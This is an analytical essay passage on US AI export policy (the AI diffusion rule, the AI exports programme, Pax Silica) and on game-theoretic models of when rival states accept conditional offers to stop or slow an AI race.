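The most detailed American attempt to attach conditions to chip exports lasted four months. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could buy chips up to a cap.

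The basic cap for a middle-tier country was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over the three years from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A government could double its cap to about 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Companies could go beyond the cap if they met strict security standards. A qualifying company from a top-tier country could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25% in total outside the top tier.

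The doubled cap was a conditional offer of more chips in return for alignment. The basic cap would have kept most countries from building frontier AI on their own without asking them to promise anything. By late 2024 the American company xAI had about 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis, twice what a middle-tier country could buy in three years under the basic cap. With a cap like this, the leader gives up less than it would by offering benefits in return for restraint, but the recipient gets only a restriction, which gives it a reason to look for another supplier.

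The tiers also caused resentment. Singapore, Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland were all in the middle tier, and the rule contained no clear test for moving up. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status". Because the withdrawal came so early, nobody knows how many governments would have signed an arrangement to double their caps.

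### The American AI exports programme

The Trump administration then moved from rationing exports of American AI to promoting them. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and name the countries where they hope to sell them. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One of the order's stated purposes is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

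A country that gets a package has to pay for it and follow American export controls, but it does not have to limit its own AI research or adopt safety rules. A government that has just bought an American data centre is less likely to buy one from Huawei, so the United States gets some of the effect of allegiance without asking the government to declare it. This is close to the commercial approach that Amodei rejected in June 2026.

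### What Pax Silica members agree to

Pax Silica gives this commercial effort a diplomatic side. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as the front end of the drive to promote American technology abroad. But Commerce Department guidance released in March did not explain how the initiative would fit with the exports programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

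Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Two of them, Singapore and Israel, had been in the middle tier of the diffusion rule less than a year earlier. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a US technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU signed as a body in June.

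The *Pax Silica Declaration* consists almost entirely of general intentions. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers. They intend to strengthen investment security, build trusted networks and data centres, and act against dumping and overcapacity. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies, which presumably include export controls. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The text contains no quantities, deadlines or penalties, and does not mention China.

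It also has no clause about limiting AI development or testing models for danger. It sets no conditions on democracy or surveillance, which were central to Amodei's proposal, and Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy, joined in June 2026. Pax Silica therefore resembles the entente strategy in building a coalition around the AI supply chain, but has a different test for membership.

The AI Opportunity Statement (in full, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*) is a separate, looser document that 35 countries signed around the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The signatories say they want to promote "pro-innovation regulation", cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, expand access to compute, and explore exporting their AI technology together. They support both open and closed models.

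The Pax Silica declaration's approach to regulation differs from the designs of O'Keefe, Belfield and Trager. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a little stronger than the declaration itself, which also mentions "secure and trusted" AI and would not stop a country from requiring safety tests. Still, a government that wanted to please Washington would be unlikely to see the declaration as a reason to regulate frontier AI more tightly.

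The benefits so far may be useful, but they fall far short of a share in the wealth that frontier AI might create. In *AI security* (IANS, 2026), an Indian news agency report, the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, lists a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing course with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Members also get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best option available.

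### The draft letter of August 2026

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell countries that they could not belong to both the American coalition and China's competing framework, which would be a much firmer condition (the report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*). China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan was the only state known to have joined both.

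The draft letter describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It says a country cannot keep this commitment while belonging to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations of their members. The letter does not name China, but Reuters reports that Washington hopes to starve China of resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI.

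The letter is addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but the passages Reuters quotes are about the Declaration, which fewer countries have signed. Exclusivity would be a condition of joining Pax Silica later for countries that have signed only the statement, and a new condition of membership for those that have already joined. Stanciuc points out that the framework is non-binding, and the letter seems to be an attempt to make up for that.

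Membership of an international organisation is public, so that part of the proposed condition is clear. The condition is vague about which organisations duplicate each other. A government could argue that a Chinese-led body concerned with development does not duplicate an American-led one concerned with supply chains. It is also unclear from the quoted passages whether a member may buy Chinese data centres or use Chinese models. If it may, the condition governs diplomatic membership much more than the technology a country depends on.

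There is still no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not learn when it would be sent or whether the text would change first, and the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* says Washington has signalled that a country may not be able to belong to both groups. But on 22 October, more than two months after the leak, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both.

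The published terms remain those of the Declaration, which does not require exclusivity, but a government thinking of joining should assume that Washington may demand it later. Before signing, the government might reasonably ask for a written answer about which other memberships and purchases are acceptable.

Membership also does not guarantee a supply of chips, which come under separate export rules. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that gives cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences by proving that they serve no restricted users. The rule is meant to stop restricted users from renting chips remotely, a gap in the earlier controls. According to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and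 Singapore while it worked out how to comply.

Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so even the earliest members can lose access to chips, at least temporarily. The new rule is also a more precise demand than the draft letter, because it concerns who uses particular machines. A cloud company can try to prove that with customer records, but it is much harder to prove that a whole country is sufficiently loyal.

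### Restraint has hardly been tried

The table compares what each proposal and policy requires of the states that accept it.

| Proposal or policy | Restraint in building AI | Safety rules | Allegiance or supply-chain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | No | Yes, including for the leader | Joint controls on states that undercut the rules |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No, unless combined with a single joint project | Yes, with international certification | No chips for uncertified states |
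| Jurisdictional certification | No | Yes, for civilian AI | Trade limits on uncertified states |
| MAGIC | Yes, for everyone outside the consortium | Yes, within the consortium | Joint enforcement of the moratorium |
| AI diffusion rule | No promise, but chip caps with a similar effect | Security standards for some data centres | Alignment with US policy in return for a higher cap |
| AI exports programme | No | No | Purchase of American systems |
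| Pax Silica Declaration | No | No | Yes, but non-binding |
| AI Opportunity Statement | No | No, and it favours light regulation | Yes, but mostly symbolic |
| Draft letter of August 2026 | No | No | No membership of conflicting initiatives |

The academic proposals mostly require safety rules, and MAGIC also requires restraint. The American policies mostly require allegiance or cooperation on supply chains. One explanation is that the current US government does not want AI to slow down. Helberg told IANS that "there's no ceiling to technology" and presented innovation as a growing pie. An administration that believes this has little reason to reward friendly countries for holding back, especially when most could not build frontier AI anyway. It would benefit immediately from their minerals, factories and customers.

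This limits what anyone can learn from Pax Silica's growth. Twenty-five signatures show that many governments will sign a non-binding declaration that requires little of them and might bring investment. They are weak evidence that the same governments would accept exclusivity, and almost no evidence that a state with a serious AI programme would give up that programme. None of these American policies includes an offer to China or the entente strategy's central bargain, in which a rival stops competing in exchange for benefits and security.

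## When a state gains by accepting

A government that receives a conditional offer has to weigh a benefit that may never arrive against what it could get by refusing. A short calculation shows which quantities matter. Nobody can measure them for a real state, so the numbers in the next two subsections are illustrative and their units are arbitrary.

### A state that is not racing

Take a state that has no frontier AI programme and doesn't want one. Let B be the value of the promised benefit and p the chance that the leader keeps its promise. Let c be the cost of meeting the condition, and o the state's outside option, meaning the best it can do if it refuses. The state gains by accepting if:

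p × B − c > o

The state incurs c whether or not the benefit arrives, so p applies only to B. For the state to gain by accepting, p must exceed (o + c) / B.

| Situation | B | c | o | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0.5 |
| A competing supplier improves the outside option | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.8 |
| A threat from the leader worsens the outside option | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 |
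| The leader doubles the benefit | 200 | 20 | 30 | 0.25 |
| The leader halves the cost of the condition | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0.4 |

If the outside option in the starting case rose to 80 or more, the state would have no reason to accept even a promise it fully trusted.

A threat lowers the trust a state needs to accept an offer, just as a bigger benefit does, but it leaves the state worse off. If p is 0.4, the threatened state accepts and can expect 20, less than the 30 it had before the threat. The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would both raise the benefit of accepting and make refusing worse, for example by sharing chips among members and denying them to everyone else.

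The rule assumes that a state ends up with nothing if the leader cheats it. Some states could go back to their outside option, and for them the rule becomes p > c / (B − o). In the starting case, p then has to exceed only about 0.29 instead of 0.5. A state therefore needs much less trust to accept a condition it can easily reverse. A demand to leave a competing organisation or remove a competitor's data centres may do a state little harm at first, but accepting it takes more trust if the state can't return to its old suppliers on the same terms.

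### Why a rival is harder to persuade

A rival that refuses the offer can keep racing, and the value of doing so depends on its chance of winning. Suppose the rival values winning at 100, losing at −20, and accepting an offer that the leader honours at 40. If it accepts and the leader cheats, it gets −20, the same as losing, because it has already stopped its own programme.

With a 25% chance of winning, the rival can expect 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10 from racing. If p is the chance that the coalition keeps its promise, accepting is worth 40p − 20(1 − p), or 60p − 20, so the rival should accept if p exceeds 0.5. With a 45% chance of winning, racing is worth 34 and p has to exceed 0.9. At 50%, racing is worth 40, the same as the offer, so the rival has no reason to stop even if the promise is certain to be kept.

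The offer is therefore least attractive to a close rival, which has the most to lose by stopping. Its acceptance would also matter most, because a close rival puts the most pressure on the leader to rush. The leader could offer more, but if a rival had a 45% chance of winning and there were only a 50% chance that the leader would keep its word, the rival would want an offer worth more than 88, nearly as much as winning.

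The leader could also pull further ahead. If that cut the rival's chance of winning from 45% to 25%, the rival would need far less trust to accept the same offer. The entente strategy follows this logic, with the coalition building its lead first and making the offer to its worst adversaries last. But p may fall as the lead grows, because a leader that is far ahead has less to fear from breaking its promise.

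### Sharing technology to stop a race

In the calculation above, each side chooses only once. In practice, a rival can start racing again if the leader cheats, and the leader knows this. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, use a formal model to find when that threat is enough to sustain a deal. The title refers to nuclear non-proliferation, which they treat as a precedent.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, which move repeatedly over many periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each period they take these steps:

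1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. If a discovery takes a state past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, that state has "transformative AI" and the race is over. From then on the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser pays a cost.
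4. If the race isn't over, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries are also valuable along the way. The leader keeps the full value of what only it knows but loses some of that value by sharing, because the two states split the value of whatever they both know. The laggard can use shared knowledge without risking a failure, because the leader has already tested it.

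Without a deal, the states race until one of them wins or the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader doesn't share its last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, they go back to racing and never resume the deal, a punishment game theorists call a "grim trigger".

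Both sides can gain from this arrangement. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### Why the gap can be too large

Stafford and Trager find that, under some conditions, a deal becomes easier as the laggard falls further behind. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary AI discoveries aren't worth much, a distant laggard stops by itself. If failures do enough harm, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, because it wants to prevent the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

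If ordinary discoveries are more valuable, though, a laggard does research even when it has almost no chance of winning. A leader that is far ahead then has little fear of losing and would rather not share its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect, because a deal is possible only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

In the paper's worked example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the trailing state is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both states prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

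Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, which is perhaps the model's least intuitive result. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one, because it no longer feared losing enough to make concessions in exchange for certainty. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

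This complicates the entente strategy, which treats a larger lead as better. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants helps if the Hopeless Laggard effect holds, but it could remove the leader's reason to keep sharing if the Goldilocks effect holds. The Goldilocks case seems closer to the present, since AI is already valuable enough that Chinese labs have a commercial reason to continue even if they never take the lead. But the model measures the gap in discoveries, and nobody knows how many months correspond to a gap of two discoveries.

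The model also assumes that the laggard can stop research for many periods and then immediately resume at full strength. A real country that had closed its labs could not do this, so its threat to resume research, which makes the leader keep its side of the deal, would weaken over time. The model includes only two states, so the laggard can't get its technology from anyone else.

### When one side cannot check on the other

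Stafford and Trager also used two extensions of the model to test whether the deal survives poor monitoring. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. Secrecy is tempting because the leader keeps sending technology while the laggard tries to overtake it. But the laggard can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would expose the research and end the deal.

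In their numerical results, the laggard would cheat for some values, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. For other values, the laggard has no reason to cheat even though nobody could detect it as it happens, for example when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when failures are frequent or damaging. Stafford and Trager also suggest that a little undetected cheating could help, since it might persuade laggards to join without worrying the leader much.

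In the second extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't tell whether the leader is sharing as promised. The two states therefore agree that the leader will share one piece of knowledge at set intervals. This can also work if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to produce transformative AI. But a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though neither state cheated.

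These results show that perfect inspection isn't always necessary. They don't cover the case where neither side can see what the other is doing, because each extension hides only one state's actions. The leader's discoveries remain visible in the first extension, and the laggard's research remains visible in the second.

### Why money can fail where technology works

Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stop. Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes works, even in some cases where sharing technology doesn't. But payments, unlike shared technology, let the gap grow, because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard is paid to do nothing. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader can stop paying.

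The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying a little earlier, and the laggard would respond by leaving earlier still. If both sides carry this reasoning back to the start, they never make a deal. The problem is worst when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when the payments will end. A single large payment in advance is no better, since the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

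Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard, but do not model it. API access would presumably work more like money than like shared technology. A state that only uses the leader's model doesn't learn how to build one, so the gap grows and its threat to return to the race weakens. In the deal they do model, the leader shares older technology, which keeps the laggard a fixed distance behind. An offer to a rival would then have to include some know-how.

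### Sharing benefits to make a race safer

Even if the rival refuses to stop, sharing might still make the race less dangerous. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

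Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

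In the simplest case, all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, its safety level is Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. The second team could overtake it only by taking more risk, and at that level of safety the extra chance of disaster just cancels the advantage of winning. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

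A believable promise to share the benefits of AI makes losing less bad, so it can be read as a reduction in e. Armstrong and colleagues themselves list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
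| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster in every row, and having fewer teams usually does too. With enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two, so persuading some competitors to leave the race would be useful even if others stayed.

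Transparency can make a race safer or more dangerous, even though the safest teams are those that know nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing capabilities reduces the pressure to take risks if states discover that they are far apart, and increases it if they discover that they are close.

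One problem with applying the model to conditional offers is that the form of sharing matters. Safety depends on Δ / e, the leader's lead divided by its rival's enmity, so if the leader shares technology that halves both, safety stays the same. Medicines and money could reduce enmity without affecting the lead, while the weights of a frontier model might reduce the lead more than the enmity.

The other is that the losers in this model benefit from sharing even though they raced. A conditional offer excludes those states. If the leader shares only with states that stop competing, a rival that keeps racing has no reason to fear defeat any less, and the coalition's military superiority would probably make that rival fear it more. So a leader whose main concern is an accident has a reason to promise some benefits to everyone, including a defeated rival, even though that leaves the leader with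 less to bargain with.

### The charge that the strategy provokes a race

Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* makes a stronger objection to the entente strategy. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so he considers the race to build it a suicide race. If the West follows the strategy, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will cut corners on safety.

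The argument makes two claims that can be accepted separately. The claim about China is hard to test. Stafford and Trager cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Anthropic points out that Beijing's main programmes for domestic chips began years before the American export controls. Chinese ambition therefore predates the entente proposal. But wanting to lead in a technology is different from rushing to build AGI before an enemy does, and an announced American plan for military superiority could well turn that ambition into a rush.

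The claim about control changes what an offer should ask for. Suppose the rival from the earlier example, with a 45% chance of winning, also faces a 20% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone. If the rival stops but the leader carries on with the same 20% risk, the rival still needs p to exceed 0.9, because it faces the same danger either way. If the rival's withdrawal lets the leader slow down and halve the risk to 10%, p has to exceed only about 0.65. A shared danger therefore makes the rival more willing to accept only if the leader will respond to its withdrawal by reducing the risk.

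If Tegmark is right that the danger is close to certain, an offer that asks only the rival to stop is useless to both sides, because the leader would still build AGI. He proposes that both countries develop "tool AI", which they can control and use for specific purposes, and forbid AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. He expects each to do this out of self-interest, just as they already regulate medicines and aircraft. He then expects them to strong-arm the rest of the world into following, which smaller states might find nearly as coercive as the entente.

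One reader replied to Tegmark that the disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, because someone who thinks AI will probably stay under control and that a Chinese victory would be permanent can accept much of Tegmark's description of the race and still want to win it.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to answer that person without disputing either belief. The paper is about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower other states and break its promises without suffering consequences. The second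 is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

They argue first that a race to superintelligence could start a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States about to build it might attack American data centres first. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but secrecy is unlikely to work at that scale. Its rivals might also hold back if they thought they could win, but that requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. This is a direct problem for the entente strategy, because a well-informed rival would be most tempted to attack when the coalition has a comfortable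 lead.

The other dangers are losing control of AI and losing democracy. An overwhelming advantage over every other military probably requires AI to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the developers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to end democracy in the winning country, even if that country had raced to protect democracy.

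Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, a race between the two sides at 1, racing alone at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will too. Inspections would not have to be perfect to give it that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 12, the state should race however much it trusted the other side.

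A state might race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. For example, American leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China builds it if they don't. If they considered Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they would build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

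The argument is weakest in the value it assigns to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security and have no wish to dominate. A government that believed it could control superintelligence and hoped for lasting dominance, an "eternal 1991", might put a very high value on winning alone, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Someone who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage can also reject their argument, but then has much less reason to race. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner's advantage may be smaller than supporters of racing expect and the dangers greater.

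*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether two states pause or race depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be and how close the states are. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is smaller and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, it can be stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

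A believable promise to share benefits would also leave more room for a mutual pause, because it would reduce the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues think that room is limited now but growing, because worry about losing control is increasing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### The reply that democracies must lead to bargain at all

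Supporters of the strategy answer that nobody can negotiate restraint while trailing in AI. Anthropic calls a democratic lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. It also describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped or slowed down, and says he can't see how anyone could convince them to stop.

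Several of the models support part of this reply. A rival that expects to lose needs less trust to accept an offer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead allows more safety, and Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely between near equals. These findings don't make it safe to extend the lead indefinitely. The Goldilocks effect and the risk of a pre-emptive attack suggest that a leader should make its offer while the rival still has something to bargain with, but Amodei's sequence leaves the most serious rival until last.

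Amodei's view of speed has also changed. The 2024 strategy included "scaling quickly", but in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow its improvement of AI so that work on the risks can keep up. He still worries that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. If so, the coalition needs China's cooperation well before it has isolated China.

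The leader might also slow down without offering benefits to win anyone's agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Neither pays the other to hold back. Whenever the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they always race. If it is high, holding back is stable and an all-out race is not. At levels in between, either can happen.

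Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case two details would matter to anyone designing an offer. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because one company can build a larger lead before the other responds. In the pacing strategy they study, only the company in front waits for safety to catch up, while the one behind develops at full speed until the two are level. A leader that did this would avoid much of the danger but give up the large lead that Anthropic wants.

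## Why the leader's promise may not be believed

A state that receives an offer has to estimate p, the chance that the leader will keep its promise. The estimate can't rest on the leader's sincerity alone, because a leader that is sincere today can still have good reason to break the promise in five years.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists worked out this problem to explain war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that they bluff about their strength. Another part is the commitment problem, in which two sides fail to make a bargain they would both like because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. A state that is growing stronger can promise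 to leave its neighbour alone, but no court will enforce that promise, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when each side fully knows the other's strength and aims. The weaker side compares what it can secure by fighting now with what the stronger side can give it before the shift, plus what it could still bargain for afterwards.

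A rival that considers leaving the AI race faces the same comparison. The rival in the earlier example has a 45% chance of winning, and values racing at 34 and an honoured offer at 40. Suppose the leader can deliver benefits worth 20 at once, and that after closing its labs the rival would have only enough leverage to extract another 5. The rival can then count on only 25, which is less than the 34 from racing, so it keeps racing even if the leader would have been willing to provide the full 40.

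A small state with no AI programme has a milder version of the problem. If it moves its ministries onto American systems and turns away Chinese suppliers, it loses the alternative that gave the leader a reason to court it. The leader delivers the promised benefits over many years, and may need the small state less each year.

### When a promise holds without enforcement

States keep many promises that nobody can enforce, usually because they want the other side to keep cooperating. A repeated game shows when this motive is enough to make a state keep its promise.

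Suppose the leader has promised a recipient access to its models every year. By breaking the promise it would make a one-off gain of 50, perhaps by giving the scarce computing capacity to its own labs. If it keeps the promise, it receives cooperation worth v a year, starting next year. It also values the future less than the present. With a discount factor d of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today, one the year after for 81%, and so on. Adding up all the future years gives:

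value of continued cooperation = v × d / (1 − d)

If cooperation is worth 10 a year, its value is 10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 90. That is more than 50, so the leader keeps its word. If cooperation is worth only 4 a year, its value is 36, so the leader breaks its promise. The leader keeps its promise only if cooperation is worth more than about 5.6 a year.

This assumes that the recipient would stop cooperating for good after a single breach. If the recipient resumed cooperating after two years, the leader would lose only 9 + 8.1 = 17.1, far less than the 50 it gained from the breach. So a country that can't manage for long without the leader's models can do little to deter a breach, whatever it threatens.

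### What a decisive strategic advantage changes

In this game, whether the leader keeps its promise depends on v, how much worse off it would be without the recipient's cooperation. A decisive strategic advantage could shrink v to almost nothing. The leader might design its own chipmaking machines and no longer need Dutch ones, manage without allied bases, or use threats to get what it used to buy. If v falls to 0, the leader breaks any promise that requires it to give something up, however patient it is.

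Expecting such an advantage can be enough to spoil a deal. Suppose everyone expects cooperation to be worth 10 a year for four more years and nothing after that, which is worth about 31 today when discounted. The leader would gain more than that by breaking the promise now, while it still needs its partners, so partners who can work this out won't rely on the promise.

Cooperation might remain valuable to the leader for several reasons. Its advantage might not be decisive. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, and that this is technically very demanding. The advantage might also be temporary, and a leader that expects others to catch up has to think about how they will treat it then. Or the leader might still need things that AI can't easily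 replace, such as minerals, territory, or consent from people it does not want to rule by force.

A promise is also easier to believe when the leader has little to gain by breaking it, and AI could make some promises more believable in this way. If AI made the leader ten times richer, providing a fixed sum of money or a supply of cheap medicines would be a much smaller sacrifice. But a promise to share power gets no easier to keep as the leader grows stronger. So a poor country that has been promised vaccines has less to fear from the leader gaining a decisive strategic advantage than a rival that has been promised safety.

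### How the United States might show restraint

Patell, of GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival would care about this promise most. The United States would have a self-interested motive for making it believable, since a country that expected to be trampled might attack first.

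Other nations may doubt the leader's promise for two reasons. The power shift problem is that a government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power, and penalties that look large today may look trivial later. The type shift problem is that the government's intentions can change, because new people take office and the same people may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

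A government can try to prove its intentions by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest consider four ways of doing so:

| Type of signal | When the government pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
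| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth little next to what AI makes possible |

Sunk and instalment costs don't make the leader's promise credible. A costly signal works only if a well-meaning state is willing to bear a higher cost to send it than an aggressive one. But an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early war, because it can dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore accept the cost, wait, and break its word once it was strong enough.

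A leading state could tie its hands by making a promise that would damage its reputation if broken, but this has the same weakness as relying on a repeated game, because a state that no longer needs the international system has little to fear from a bad reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter, because leading a world that admires you is better than ruling one that hates you, but that it probably isn't enough by itself.

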